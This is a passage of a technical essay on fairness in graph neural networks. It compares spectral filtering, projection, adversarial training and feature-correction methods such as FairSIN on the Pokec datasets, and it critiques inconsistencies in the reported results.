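| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 |

Adding the columns gives region, and subtracting the second from the first gives the label:

s = v₁ + v₂ and y = v₁ − v₂.

In units of these two patterns, the spectrum of region is (1, 1) and the spectrum of the label is (1, −1). A plot of magnitudes would show the same two bars for both, which looks like complete overlap.

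No frequency filter can separate region from label. A filter with factors h₁ and h₂ turns region into h₁v₁ + h₂v₂, which is zero only if both factors are zero, and that removes the label too. Yet region and label are uncorrelated, because the blocks are equally large and so half the users in each region have a positive label.

Projection uses this fact. It subtracts the best-fitting multiple of s from a signal. For y, the coefficient is (s·y)/(s·s), where the dot stands for the sum of products over all users. Because s·y = 0, projection leaves the label y unchanged. Applied to s, it returns zero. Projection therefore removes the direction v₁ + v₂ without affecting the perpendicular direction v₁ − v₂. A filter cannot do this because it has to scale v₁ and v₂ separately.

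Partial filtering can even create a disparity in a signal that had none, if the filter is chosen only by the size of region's coefficients. Suppose a filter erases v₂ to remove half of region's energy. The original label had the same average in both regions because the differences between regions in its v₁ and v₂ components cancelled. Without v₂, the label becomes v₁, which averages 1/2 in one region and −1/2 in the other.

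### Correlation as a signed sum over frequencies

The two networks differ in their overlap but not in the correlation between region and label, which is zero in both. Parseval's identity connects the two quantities. The eigenvectors in V are perpendicular and of length one, so the transform preserves products between signals:

s·y = Σ s̃ᵢỹᵢ,

with the sum running over all frequencies. If we first subtract the mean from each signal and scale it to length one, the left side is the ordinary correlation coefficient c. A frequency where s̃ᵢ and ỹᵢ have the same sign adds to c, and one where the signs differ subtracts from it.

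A plot of magnitudes leaves out these signs. The most it can supply is a limit:

|c| ≤ Σ |s̃ᵢ| |ỹᵢ|.

If the right side is zero, as in the network with separate frequencies, the correlation c must be zero. If the magnitudes are identical, the right side is 1 and c can be anything from −1 to 1. Low overlap therefore guarantees that region and label are nearly uncorrelated, but high overlap doesn't mean they are correlated.

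Spectral measures used for related problems do keep the signs. Navarro and colleagues measure how unevenly a graph links its groups, and the frequency version of their measure multiplies the coefficients of one group by those of another and adds the products. Their task is to estimate an unknown graph from data on its nodes, not to classify the nodes. The trade-off is conditional there too, because their bounds show that an estimate need not lose accuracy if the true graph already links the groups evenly.

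### What projection removes from the label

With both signals centred and scaled to length one, projection turns y into y − cs. The energy that remains is

(y − cs)·(y − cs) = 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c²,

so projection removes a share c² of the label's variation. In the six-user graph, the correlation between region and label is 0.71, and projection removes half of the label's variation around its mean. This is the same loss as the four ninths of total energy found earlier, since one ninth of the label's energy there is a constant that projection leaves in place.

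Sasaki lists the correlation for Pokec and the knowledge graphs. The values below are calculated from the number of people in each combination of group and label. The Occupation and Sport rows use the base rates and group sizes from Qian and colleagues' data.

| Dataset | Correlation c | Label variation removed, c² |
|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 0.02 | 0.03% |
| Pokec-z, reduced | 0.03 | 0.09% |
| Pokec-n, reduced | 0.03 | 0.10% |
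| DBpedia | 0.13 | 1.6% |
| Occupation | 0.36 | 13% |
| Wikidata | 0.46 | 21% |
| Sport | 0.85 | 73% |

In Pokec, region and label have similar magnitudes over most of the frequency range, but their correlation is only 0.03, so the positive and negative products of their spectral coefficients must almost cancel. In this respect, Pokec is closer to the network with spectra (1, 1) and (1, −1) than the plots suggest. The overlap in the plots limits what a frequency filter can do, but it doesn't show that the label carries much information about region. Projection could remove all linear dependence on region from the recorded labels while removing only about a thousandth of their variation.

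The correlation also has a simple relation to base rates. If w is one group's share of the population and b is the overall share of positive labels, then

|c| = base rate gap × √(w(1 − w) / (b(1 − b))).

When the groups are the same size and the labels are equally common, the correlation equals the base rate gap. In every case, the correlation depends on the same four counts as the cost floor, so rewiring the friendships would change each term of the signed sum but not the total. The graph does not affect what projection removes from the recorded labels. It determines only how the correlation is spread over the frequencies, and so what is lost by filtering. The claim that spectral overlap determines the cost therefore applies to methods that work frequency by frequency, but not to every way of making a graph classifier fair.

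### Energy is not accuracy

A loss of 0.09 percent on Pokec-z is consistent with the accuracy floor of 1.2 points for exact parity, because c² measures the change in a continuous signal, while parity applies to decisions.

Suppose that both regions and both labels are equally common and that the correlation is 0.46. The base rates are then 73 and 27 percent. Projection replaces y with y − 0.46s, which takes these values:

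| Region and label | Share of all users | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1, y = 1 | 36.5% | 0.54 |
| s = 1, y = −1 | 13.5% | −1.46 |
| s = −1, y = 1 | 13.5% | 1.46 |
| s = −1, y = −1 | 36.5% | −0.54 |

The average is now zero in both regions, and 21 percent of the label's energy is gone. But every value still has the sign of the original label, so a classifier that predicts a positive label for values above zero gets every label right. It selects 73 percent of one region and 27 percent of the other, which leaves ΔSP at 46 points. Closing that gap in the decisions would lower accuracy by at least 23 points, half the base rate gap. A small c² therefore does not guarantee that parity is possible with little loss of accuracy, and a large c² does not by itself imply a large loss.

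*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* describes the same difficulty. It measures disparity in predicted probabilities as their dot product with a group vector z. The entries of z are 1/n₁ for the n₁ members of one group and −1/n₂ for the n₂ members of the other, and z is then scaled to length one, so the dot product is proportional to the difference between the groups' average probabilities. The paper uses this measure as a continuous stand-in for ΔSP, because the jump at the decision threshold makes it hard, and sometimes impossible, to relate the two.

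The same paper tests both ways of removing group information. One method adds γzzᵀ to the Laplacian, so each round of averaging also subtracts γ times the current difference between the groups, measured along z. Two other methods find the low-frequency eigenvectors with some component along z and raise their frequencies, so those patterns fade sooner. Because these two methods act on whole eigenvectors, any part of the label in the same eigenvectors fades too.

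On German, a credit dataset, targeting z directly barely changed the lowest eigenvalues but greatly reduced the correlation of their eigenvectors with z. The methods that target eigenvectors changed the eigenvalues more and reduced the correlations relatively little. When each correlation was divided by its eigenvalue, to account for how long the pattern persists, all three methods achieved a similar reduction. The gap between projection and filtering was small on this dataset, although it can be total in the four-block network.

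The paper also varied how strongly the sensitive attribute correlates with the label in a synthetic network with two communities, where the label is the user's community. A bias parameter b sets this correlation. When b is near 0, the attribute is random, and the methods produced nearly the same results as the unmodified model. When b is near 1, the correlation is strong, and the methods improved parity but lowered accuracy.

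This agrees with the idea that the loss of accuracy rises with correlation, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of correlation. The same parameter also changes the correlations with the features, and it brings the probabilities of links within and between communities closer together, until they are almost equal and the links provide little information about the label. A better test of the spectral account would hold the correlation fixed and move the label from one set of frequencies to another.

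### How unequal group sizes affect the spectrum

Some of the mismatch in the Pokec plots may have nothing to do with friendships. Kose and colleagues code region as −1 and 1, and the reduced Pokec-z sample has 4,851 users in one region and 2,808 in the other. The average of s is therefore −0.27 instead of zero. On a connected graph with equal degrees, a constant signal has all its energy at frequency zero, so this average alone gives region a coefficient there of

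(2,808 − 4,851)/√7,659 = −23.3.

The squared coefficients of a signal of 1s and −1s add up to the number of users, so they average 1. A coefficient of −23.3 would stand out in any plot. The labels in Pokec-z are almost evenly split, and their coefficient at frequency zero is only −0.6.

| | Pokec-z, reduced | Pokec-n, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Average of region, s | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Average of label, y | −0.01 | −0.11 |
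| Region's coefficient at frequency zero | −23.3 | −24.1 |
| Label's coefficient at frequency zero | −0.6 | −8.6 |
| Share of region's energy at frequency zero | 7.1% | 9.4% |

These values would be the same if users had chosen their friends at random. In the real networks, users have different numbers of friends, so the pattern at frequency zero is not constant. If region is unrelated to the number of friends, the coefficient at frequency zero is somewhat smaller and the rest of the constant spreads to other frequencies. Even so, one of the roughly three frequencies where region dominates may reflect little more than one region having more users.

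That peak would be a poor target for a fairness method. Adding the same number to everyone's score does not change the difference between the groups' averages, nor does it change the scores' inner product with z, because the entries of z sum to zero. Erasing frequency zero on a graph with equal degrees would therefore leave the difference unchanged.

But group sizes cannot explain the whole pattern. In Pokec-z, about 93 percent of region's energy remains after subtracting the average. Kose and colleagues count 1,730 links between regions and 39,370 within them in the reduced sample, so about 4.2 percent of links cross regions. The equal-degree formula gives region a mean frequency of 0.084, and subtracting the average raises it only to 0.09, so region is still a very smooth signal on this network. Subtracting the average from s and y before the transform would show how many of the three peaks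 come from friendships, and plotting the signed products s̃ᵢỹᵢ would show which peaks contribute to the disparity in the labels.

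## Filters that suppress the frequencies carrying the sensitive attribute

Kose and colleagues' filters exploit the mismatch between the two spectra. Designing one requires only the graph and every user's region, not features or labels, so the same filter can serve any classifier on that network. The filter can be applied to the features before a classifier averages them, or to the predictions afterwards.

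### Measuring how much region the averaging step carries

Suppose a filter with response h̃ᵢ at frequency λᵢ acts on the features before one round of neighbour averaging. Averaging multiplies each component by 1 − λᵢ, so the filter and the averaging together amount to a single matrix,

Ā = V diag((1 − λ₁)h̃₁, …, (1 − λ_N)h̃_N) Vᵀ.

Column i of Ā holds the weights that user i's new value places on every user in the network. Multiplying the region signal s by this column adds the weights on one region and subtracts the weights on the other, so the result is zero if user i draws equally on both. The bias measure ρ is the length of the vector of all N results:

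ρ = ‖sᵀĀ‖.

In terms of frequencies, sᵀĀ is a vector with entries s̃ᵢ(1 − λᵢ)h̃ᵢ, multiplied by Vᵀ. The eigenvectors are perpendicular and of length one, so multiplying by Vᵀ does not change the vector's length, and

ρ² = Σ s̃ᵢ²(1 − λᵢ)²h̃ᵢ².

A frequency contributes a lot to ρ if the region attribute has a large coefficient there, averaging preserves that frequency, and the filter lets it through. We can choose only the filter, so we group the other two factors as mᵢ = |s̃ᵢ||1 − λᵢ|, which gives ρ² = Σ mᵢ²h̃ᵢ².

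In the six-user graph, all of region's energy is at frequency 2/3, where averaging keeps a third of it. Without a filter, ρ is √6/3, or about 0.82. Removing that frequency reduces ρ to zero and changes the weights behind user 1's new value as follows.

| Weight on | Plain averaging | With frequency 2/3 erased |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0 | −1/18 |
| Each of the two friends in the same region | 1/3 | 5/18 |
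| The friend in the other region | 1/3 | 7/18 |
| Each of the two non-friends in the other region | 0 | 1/18 |
| Total for user 1's own region | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Total for the other region | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Filtering the features therefore has the same effect as rewiring the network. User 1 now draws equally on both regions, and some of the weight goes to people who are not user 1's friends.

When ρ is zero, every feature has the same total in both regions after averaging. This equalises the regional averages only if the regions have the same number of users, and in the reduced Pokec-z sample one region has 1.7 times as many users as the other. Navarro and colleagues correct for this with a closely related measure that divides each group's weights by the group's size. On a graph where every node has the same degree, their weighting also gives frequency zero no influence, whereas in ρ the unequal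 group sizes alone make the frequency-zero term one of the larger ones.

The measure ρ describes one round of plain averaging, but a GCN also uses self-links and nonlinear functions, so a ρ of zero would not guarantee that a trained network treats groups equally. Kose and colleagues list nonlinear measures of correlation as future work.

### Why the filter needs a minimum response

Erasing every frequency would make ρ zero but leave nothing to classify with, so Kose and colleagues impose two constraints. Each response must lie between 0 and 1, and the responses must add up to at least Nτ, with τ chosen in advance. Kose and colleagues explain in the version published in 2024 that τ = 0 allows the filter to remove everything, while τ = 1 forces every response to 1. Without the cap on each response, a filter could meet the minimum total by amplifying some frequencies while erasing many others.

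This constraint counts every removed frequency equally, however much of the label it carries. So τ limits how many frequencies the filter removes, but not how much accuracy it loses. The loss is small only if the frequencies with the largest m matter little for the label. That is plausible on Pokec, where region outweighs the label at a few low frequencies and the two are almost uncorrelated. If region and label coincided, the same procedure would erase the label's strongest components, and ρ would still improve.

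### Four ways to choose the responses

The earliest design, by Kose and colleagues, is a threshold rule. It selects every frequency whose m exceeds a fixed fraction, such as 5 percent, of the largest m. It sets the response at each selected frequency so that mᵢh̃ᵢ equals the average m of the unselected frequencies, and leaves all other responses at 1. Kose and colleagues prove that this gives a smaller upper bound on ρ than a uniform filter with the same total response. But a uniform filter is a weak baseline, because it only multiplies all features by the same number, which the classifier's learned weights can reverse.

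The later designs start from the constraint on the total response. The convex program minimises ρ itself:

minimise Σ mᵢ²h̃ᵢ², with 0 ≤ h̃ᵢ ≤ 1 and Σ h̃ᵢ ≥ Nτ.

A convex problem has no misleading local minima, so standard software finds the best solution. Kose and colleagues treat it as a search over N unknowns that needs an iterative solver. The formula for ρ² gives a shortcut, because the solution must have the form

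h̃ᵢ = min(1, c/mᵢ²),

with the constant c set so that the total response just meets the minimum. The filter shrinks a frequency more the more it contributes to ρ, and leaves it alone once mᵢ² falls below c.

The linear program replaces the squares with a plain sum and minimises Σ mᵢh̃ᵢ under the same constraints. Its solution is to sort the frequencies by m and set the largest to zero, one after another, until the allowance runs out. The last one may be only partly suppressed. Kose and colleagues derive this objective from the bound

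ρ ≤ √N Σ mᵢh̃ᵢ.

A hypothetical graph with 1,000 frequencies shows how the designs differ. On this graph, m is 20, 10 and 5 at three frequencies and 0.1 at the rest. The convex and linear programs may lower the total response by 2, and the threshold rule selects every frequency where m is above 30 percent of its largest value.

| m | Threshold rule | Linear program | Convex program |
|---|---|---|---|
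| 20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 (997 frequencies) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting ρ | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.4 |

Without a filter, ρ is 23.1, so all three designs remove most of it, and the convex program has only a small advantage. The bound for the unfiltered graph is about 4,260, more than 180 times ρ. The linear program still works well because it depends only on how the frequencies rank by m, and that ranking is the same for the bound as for ρ.

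The polynomial filter is more restricted. Its response at every frequency must follow one formula,

h̃ᵢ = h₀ + h₁(1 − λᵢ) + … + h_{L−1}(1 − λᵢ)^{L−1},

and the design chooses only the L coefficients. Since 1 − λᵢ is the effect of one round of averaging, applying this filter means averaging the features up to L − 1 times and adding the results with weights h₀ to h_{L−1}. Users could compute it by exchanging values with their friends, without anyone handling the whole graph. But a polynomial with 40 or 50 coefficients, as used for Pokec, varies smoothly with frequency. It cannot erase three frequencies among thousands and leave close neighbours of those frequencies unchanged.

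### What the designs cost to compute

All four designs begin with the eigenvectors of the Laplacian. Finding all the eigenvectors takes time proportional to N³, so the full Pokec-z sample, with 8.9 times as many users as the reduced one, would need about 700 times as much computation. The remaining steps take much less computation.

| Design | Unknowns | Work beyond the eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
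| Threshold rule | none | one pass over the N values of m |
| Convex program | N responses | an iterative solver, or a sort if one uses the formula with c |
| Linear program | N responses | a sort |
| Polynomial filter | L coefficients | an iterative solver with 2N + 1 constraints |

Kose and colleagues present the N³ step as a limit on the size of graph their method can handle. For a filter that suppresses only a handful of frequencies, the full set of eigenvectors is unnecessary, because

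z_out = z_in − Σ (1 − h̃ᵢ)(vᵢ·z_in)vᵢ,

where the sum needs to cover only the suppressed frequencies. If those lie at the low end of the spectrum, standard numerical methods can find their eigenvectors on a large sparse graph without computing the others. The polynomial design has a different way out, since ρ depends only on repeated averages of s. The limits on the individual responses are then the obstacle, as they refer to frequencies that the designer has not computed.

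### Results on Pokec

Kose and colleagues tested the filters in a two-layer GCN, with one filter before each layer. They trained on 40 percent of the users in each reduced Pokec sample, split the rest evenly between validation and testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. The comparison covers three existing methods: an adversary trained to predict region; EDITS, which alters the features and links before training; and FairDrop, which randomly drops links to make the groups' connections more balanced. The row for the threshold rule comes from Kose and colleagues' earlier paper, which used the same kind of network and training split. Accuracy is in percent, and the gaps are in percentage points.

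| Method | Pokec-z accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO | Pokec-n accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 66.52 | 6.79 | 7.26 | 64.96 | 6.79 | 7.26 |
| Adversary | 64.26 | 4.85 | 5.99 | 64.22 | 4.34 | 3.84 |
| EDITS | 62.67 | 3.17 | 4.54 | 62.67 | 4.40 | 5.38 |
| FairDrop | 66.79 | 9.11 | 8.35 | 64.33 | 4.46 | 5.02 |
| Threshold rule | 66.29 | 1.24 | 2.39 | 64.88 | 2.73 | 3.20 |
| Convex program | 66.05 | 1.08 | 2.20 | 65.07 | 2.12 | 2.42 |
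| Linear program | 66.34 | 1.23 | 2.15 | 65.05 | 2.13 | 2.39 |
| Polynomial filter | 66.32 | 3.36 | 4.21 | 65.07 | 4.39 | 5.13 |

On Pokec-z, the convex filter lowered ΔSP by 5.71 points and accuracy by 0.47 points. The standard deviation of ΔSP over the five splits was 2.45 points without the filter and 1.20 with it, so the improvement in parity is too large to be explained by variation between splits. The loss of accuracy is less certain, since accuracy varied by about 0.3 points from split to split.

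The three filters that can target individual frequencies seem to have removed as much disparity as the experiment could detect. Each Pokec-z test set has about 2,300 users. If a classifier with no underlying gap selected half of them independently, chance alone would produce an average ΔSP of about 1.7 points, because ΔSP is an absolute value and random differences don't cancel out in the average. The figure for Pokec-n is just under 2 points. The convex and linear filters are at or close to these levels, so the differences between them don't show which is better. The polynomial filter's gaps are clearly higher, as expected from its limited ability to isolate frequencies.

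On Pokec-n, the convex filter is 0.11 points more accurate than the plain GCN. In the published version, Kose and colleagues attribute this gain to the effective network having more connections than the original, as with the extra weights in the six-user graph. Denser connections may help, but the gain is smaller than the 0.2-point spread over the splits, so it needs no special explanation.

Using one filter worked about as well as using two. With a single convex filter, ΔSP on Pokec-z was 1.33 points when the filter came before the first layer and 1.13 when it came before the second. In a linear network with plain averaging, one filter and two would give identical results if the filter's responses were all 0 or 1, because the order of filtering and averaging would not matter and erasing a frequency a second time would have no effect.

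The filters left a good deal of region information in the features. Kose and colleagues add up the absolute products of region with each input feature, and the convex filter reduced this total from 4.27 to 1.98 on Pokec-z and from 4.60 to 1.94 on Pokec-n. More than 40 percent of the total remained, while most of the disparity in predictions disappeared. After the first GCN layer, the total on Pokec-z was back at 4.25, which they attribute to averaging over a network whose links follow region. The layer also multiplies the features by learned weights, so the totals before and after it are not on the same scale.

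The comparison with FairDrop is less reliable than it appears in the table, because FairDrop's results differ between two papers. On Pokec-z, its accuracy was 64.36 percent and its ΔSP 6.17 points in the earlier paper by Kose and colleagues, but 66.79 percent and 9.11 points in the later one. On Pokec-n, its ΔSP was 2.75 points in the earlier paper and 4.46 in the later one, and its earlier ΔEO of 2.86 was lower than the threshold rule's 3.20. The figures for the adversary and EDITS are the same in both papers, and neither paper explains why FairDrop's changed.

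### Filtering predictions instead of features

Kose and colleagues also applied the filters to the output of a graph-regularisation classifier by Sandryhaila and Moura. They treated the predicted labels as a graph signal, filtered it, and then assigned nodes with values above zero to one class and the rest to the other.

| Method | Pokec-z accuracy | ΔSP | Pokec-n accuracy | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
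| No filter | 64.83 | 8.33 | 65.44 | 6.27 |
| Convex program | 64.44 | 1.58 | 65.75 | 2.11 |
| Linear program | 64.70 | 1.57 | 65.80 | 2.27 |
| Polynomial filter | 64.62 | 5.19 | 65.78 | 4.90 |

The gains do not depend on retraining a GCN around the filter, which supports the approach. Equal regional averages do not guarantee equal decisions, but on Pokec enough predictions crossed zero to close most of the gap.

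### Identical baseline figures on two networks

The plain GCN has a ΔSP of 6.79 points and a ΔEO of 7.26 points on both Pokec-z and Pokec-n, with the same standard deviations of 2.45 and 3.29. Two networks with different users would almost never match on all four numbers to two decimals, so one dataset's figures are probably a copying error. The same figures appear in the earlier paper by Kose and colleagues, which suggests that the error came from there.

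In the published version, Kose and colleagues still describe improvements of 30 to 90 percent in all fairness measures, but the repeated figures give a range of 29 to 84 percent. The low end comes from the polynomial filter's ΔEO on Pokec-n, where 5.13 is 29 percent below 7.26.

The error affects the size of the improvement on one of the two networks, but the papers do not show which. It does not affect the filters' own gaps or their comparison with the adversary and EDITS. The post-processing experiment has separate baselines for the two networks, 8.33 and 6.27 points, and the filters reduce disparity on both. A corrected table would therefore probably still show a clear improvement, but the reported reduction from 6.79 to 1.08 on Pokec-z may be inaccurate.

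### The meaning of τ

The four values of τ that Kose and colleagues tried, between 0.0003 and 0.0006, do not fit the formula. The table shows Nτ for each value, along with the results of the convex filter inside the GCN.

| τ | Nτ, Pokec-z | Accuracy | ΔSP | Nτ, Pokec-n | Accuracy | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 2.3 | 66.33 | 1.34 | 1.9 | 65.07 | 2.12 |
| 0.0004 | 3.1 | 66.33 | 1.15 | 2.5 | 65.04 | 2.18 |
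| 0.0005 | 3.8 | 66.05 | 1.08 | 3.1 | 65.05 | 2.41 |
| 0.0006 | 4.6 | 66.76 | 1.49 | 3.7 | 64.97 | 2.46 |

The formula requires the responses to add up to at least Nτ, and the best solution meets that minimum exactly. With τ = 0.0004, the filter for Pokec-z would keep a total response of about 3 out of a possible 7,659. That would leave almost nothing of the features, which would make an accuracy of 66 percent very hard to explain.

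The numbers make sense if τ is the share removed, so that the responses must add up to at least N(1 − τ). The filter then removes the equivalent of two to five frequencies. This agrees with Kose and colleagues' statement that fewer than ten frequencies have a response near zero. It also agrees with their reason for choosing the range, which was that region clearly exceeds the label at about three frequencies. The conflict is clearer in the published version, where they state that τ = 0 removes all information and τ = 1 preserves it, but report the same values and the same count of suppressed frequencies. A filter built from the printed formula with the printed values will erase nearly everything.

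Because the filter can remove only two to five frequencies, the choice of frequencies matters. One of them could be frequency zero, where unequal group sizes produce a peak, although removing that peak may do little for parity.

The sweep shows no clear trade-off between fairness and accuracy. On Pokec-z, most of the fall in ΔSP occurs by the smallest τ, and accuracy then fluctuates within about 0.7 points. The closest result to a trade-off is in post-processing for the linear program on Pokec-z, where accuracy fell from 64.80 to 64.07 percent between the smallest and largest τ while ΔSP rose from 1.64 to 2.31 points. The fall in accuracy is nearly twice the standard deviation of 0.39 points over the splits, while the rise in ΔSP is within the variation. This is consistent with the idea that removing more patterns eventually lowers accuracy without improving parity. Removing tens or hundreds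 of frequencies would test this more directly, since the label should then start to lose components that the classifier needs.

The choice of range also used information that a practitioner would not have, because the spectra used to identify three frequencies were computed from the labels of all users, including those in the test sets. This probably inflated the results only slightly, as all four values of τ perform similarly. A practitioner with few labels would still need another way to decide how many frequencies to remove.

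### Weights within and between regions

To show how the convex filter changes the network, Kose and colleagues compared the total weight of links within regions and between regions before and after applying it.

| | Within regions | Between regions | Share between regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original averaging | 3,102 | 165 | 5% |
| With the convex filter | 1,824 | 1,424 | 44% |

The change is in the same direction as in the six-user graph, where the weight on the other region rose from a third to a half. Filtered averaging draws much more evenly on the two regions, although the friendships have not changed.

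The exact totals are harder to interpret. On a graph with equal degrees, the sum of all weights is N times the response at frequency zero, so a filter that suppressed this frequency would also shrink the sum. The filter is likely to suppress it on Pokec, where region has a large coefficient at frequency zero, yet the reported total hardly changes, from 3,267 to 3,248. Unequal degrees may explain part of the discrepancy, and the treatment of negative weights may explain the rest, since the filter creates them and the paper does not discuss them. The table is good evidence that the weights became more balanced, but it does not show precisely how much.

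### Designing the filter as a new set of links

In follow-up work from 2024, Kose, Mateos and Shen, in *Topological Bias Mitigation via Graph Rewiring*, search directly for a new averaging matrix Ā instead of choosing responses. They minimise

‖sᵀĀ‖₁ + β Σ |Āᵢⱼ − Âᵢⱼ|,

where the first term adds up the absolute imbalances of all users and the second penalises changes to the original weights. The parameter β takes over the role of τ, since a larger β keeps the result closer to the original network. All weights must be zero or positive, and their total must stay the same, which rules out the trivial solution of erasing everything. It would also rule out the weight of −1/18 in the six-user example.

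A further condition, ĀÂ = ÂĀ, links this to filtering. Symmetric matrices that satisfy it share a set of eigenvectors, so Ā differs from Â only in how much it scales each eigenvector. The method therefore designs a filter without computing any eigenvectors. But it must solve for a weight for every pair of users, about 29 million for the reduced Pokec-z sample, compared with 7,659 responses in the convex program. Kose and colleagues report that directly minimising the imbalance improved fairness more than the linear program did, with accuracy similar to an unmodified GNN's.

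Wang, Fesser and Weber (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Graph Learning via Fairness-Constrained Rewiring*, note that changing links to improve fairness can make predictions worse. They also show that classical rewiring, which adds or removes links to help information travel through the network, raises accuracy but reinforces the bias already present in the links. They studied changes to individual links and did not test the Pokec spectral filters, which change the weights of whole patterns at once. The evidence for those filters still comes from one research group and one social network.

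## The case that better methods can keep both accuracy and fairness

On Pokec, a perfect classifier would lose only about one point of accuracy if it had to satisfy exact parity, and region, the sensitive attribute, is almost uncorrelated with the label. Developers of fairness methods argue that any larger loss comes from crude methods, which discard useful information along with the information about the sensitive attribute.

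Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) make this argument most directly in *FairSIN*. Deleting a link or masking a feature because it reveals a user's region also removes whatever it contributes to predicting the label. They propose instead adding information that cancels the influence of region, and they report higher accuracy and smaller fairness gaps than an unmodified GCN on both Pokec networks.

Even where a trade-off exists, a better method can improve both accuracy and parity, because an ordinary GNN may fall well short of the frontier, the best achievable combinations of the two. The case depends on whether particular methods reliably bring GNNs closer to that frontier.

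### What deleting links and features removes

On the full Pokec-n sample, Yang and colleagues count an average of 16.5 neighbours per user, of whom 0.7 live in the other region. A method that balanced the regions only by deleting links would have to remove about 90 percent of them. Most of Pokec-n's links join users with the same label, so this would also remove much of what makes the graph useful for prediction.

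*FairDrop* (2021) takes a milder approach. It drops links at random but is more likely to drop those within a group, and a setting can weaken this bias until all links are equally likely to be dropped. Mild deletion changes little on Pokec, however. In Pokec-n, dropping half the links within regions and keeping every link between them would raise the share of links between regions from 4.3 to only 8.3 percent.

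EDITS changes both links and features before training to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' data. Because it can add links, it has to compare all pairs of users, about 2.3 billion on the full Pokec-z sample, and it ran out of memory there when Yang and colleagues tested it. On the reduced sample, it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points in Kose and colleagues' comparison. *FairSample* suggests that such losses occur because methods that repair the data in advance do not take the prediction task into account, so they cannot identify the information it needs.

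Masking features is also difficult because averaging over neighbours changes which features reveal the sensitive attribute, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*. On the German dataset, they masked the four features most correlated with gender and trained a GCN on the rest. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

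| Features masked | AUC | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 35.2 points |
| Top four by correlation before averaging | 73.8% | 11.4 points |
| Top four by correlation after averaging | 72.8% | 8.3 points |

FairVGNN learns its feature mask during training by adjusting each feature's probability of being kept. A discriminator predicts the sensitive attribute from the GNN's output representations, and training changes the mask until those predictions are no better than chance. A penalty on masking protects features that matter for the label. FairVGNN also limits the GNN's weight on feature j to a constant times the probability of keeping j, so a feature that is usually masked has little influence when it is kept.

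### Training against an adversary

FairGNN changes what the classifier learns from the graph and features without altering either. Dai and Wang designed it for networks where few people disclose the sensitive attribute. On Pokec, where that attribute is region, they supplied it for just 200 users. A separate GCN, the estimator, predicts the region of everyone else. Let ŝ be the known or estimated region, coded 0 or 1, and let h be the representation from which the classifier predicts a user's label. An adversary learns to predict ŝ from h.

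The objective is

min over classifier and estimator, max over adversary: L_C + L_E + αL_R − βL_A,

where

- L_C = −mean of [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)] over users with known labels, with y coded 0 or 1 and ŷ the predicted probability of a positive label;
- L_E is the same loss for the estimator's predictions, over users whose region is known;
- L_R = |Cov(ŝ, ŷ)|, which is zero when predictions have no linear relation to region;
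- L_A = −E[log a(h) | ŝ = 1] − E[log(1 − a(h)) | ŝ = 0], where a(h) is the adversary's estimate of the probability that ŝ is 1.

The adversary lowers its loss L_A by guessing region well, and the classifier lowers the total loss by making L_A large. Dai and Wang print L_A with the opposite sign, which would make the combined formula train the adversary to fail. Training starts with the estimator alone, then alternates between estimating everyone's region and updating all three networks until the results stabilize.

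Estimated regions can be enough. At the optimum, h has the same distribution for ŝ = 1 and ŝ = 0. Write p₁ and p₀ for its distribution in the two true regions, and let u and v be the shares of users truly in region 1 among those with ŝ = 1 and ŝ = 0. Then

u p₁ + (1 − u) p₀ = v p₁ + (1 − v) p₀, so (u − v)(p₁ − p₀) = 0.

If the estimator does better than chance, u differs from v, and the true distributions must be equal. Any classifier that reads only h then satisfies parity. The proof assumes that the estimator's errors are unrelated to h within each region. Dai and Wang justify this assumption by noting that the two networks share no parameters. However, both networks read the same graph and features, so a user with many friends in the other region is likely to have both a wrong estimate and an unusual representation.

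The estimator did not need to be very good. Replacing the GCN with an MLP lowered the estimator's AUC from 0.80 to 0.69 but made parity only slightly worse. The adversary and the covariance term each reduced ΔSP alone, but using both reduced it more. Dai and Wang added the covariance term because adversarial training is unstable.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *One Fits All* that earlier methods each address only one of two sources of bias. The sensitive attribute can affect the graph and features, and it can also be associated with the labels directly. They argue that methods that repair the data address only the first, and methods that constrain training address only the second. Their method, FairINV, doesn't need the sensitive attribute. It repeatedly divides users into the groups on which the model's performance differs most, then trains the model to perform equally well on all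 of them. Equal performance is a different goal from parity, because a perfect classifier has the same loss in every group but its ΔSP equals the base rate gap.

### Adding information from the other group

FairSIN cancels out information about region instead of deleting it. Suppose a feature averages 3 in one region and 1 in the other. If FairSIN adds to each user's value the average among their friends in the other region, both regional averages become 4. A user who started half a point above their region's average is still half a point above it, whereas masking the feature would also have removed that difference.

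More generally, let g measure how strongly the features point to a user's true region. Features from the other region point the opposite way, with strength −g, so adding them with weight δ leaves

g − δg = (1 − δ)g.

A δ of 1 removes the signal, and a larger δ reverses it. In the example, δ = 2 gives averages of 5 and 7.

Many Pokec users have no friends in the other region, so Yang and colleagues train an MLP to predict what those friends' features would be. The simpler version of FairSIN prepares the data in three steps:

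1. For each user i with at least one friend in the other region, average those friends' features to get dᵢ.
2. Train the MLP on these users by minimising L_F = (1/N) Σ ‖MLP(xᵢ) − dᵢ‖².
3. Replace every user's features xᵢ with xᵢ + δ MLP(xᵢ), and train any GNN on the result.

The full version repeats the correction before every layer k, on that layer's representations H:

H̃ₖ = Hₖ + δₖ MLPₖ(Hₖ), and Hₖ₊₁ = the GNN's averaging step applied to H̃ₖ.

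It also has a discriminator that predicts region from the final representations, with loss L_D. If L_T is the loss on the labels, training cycles through these updates:

1. Update each MLPₖ to minimise its own L_F − L_D.
2. Update the GNN to minimise L_T − L_D.
3. Update the discriminator to minimise L_D.

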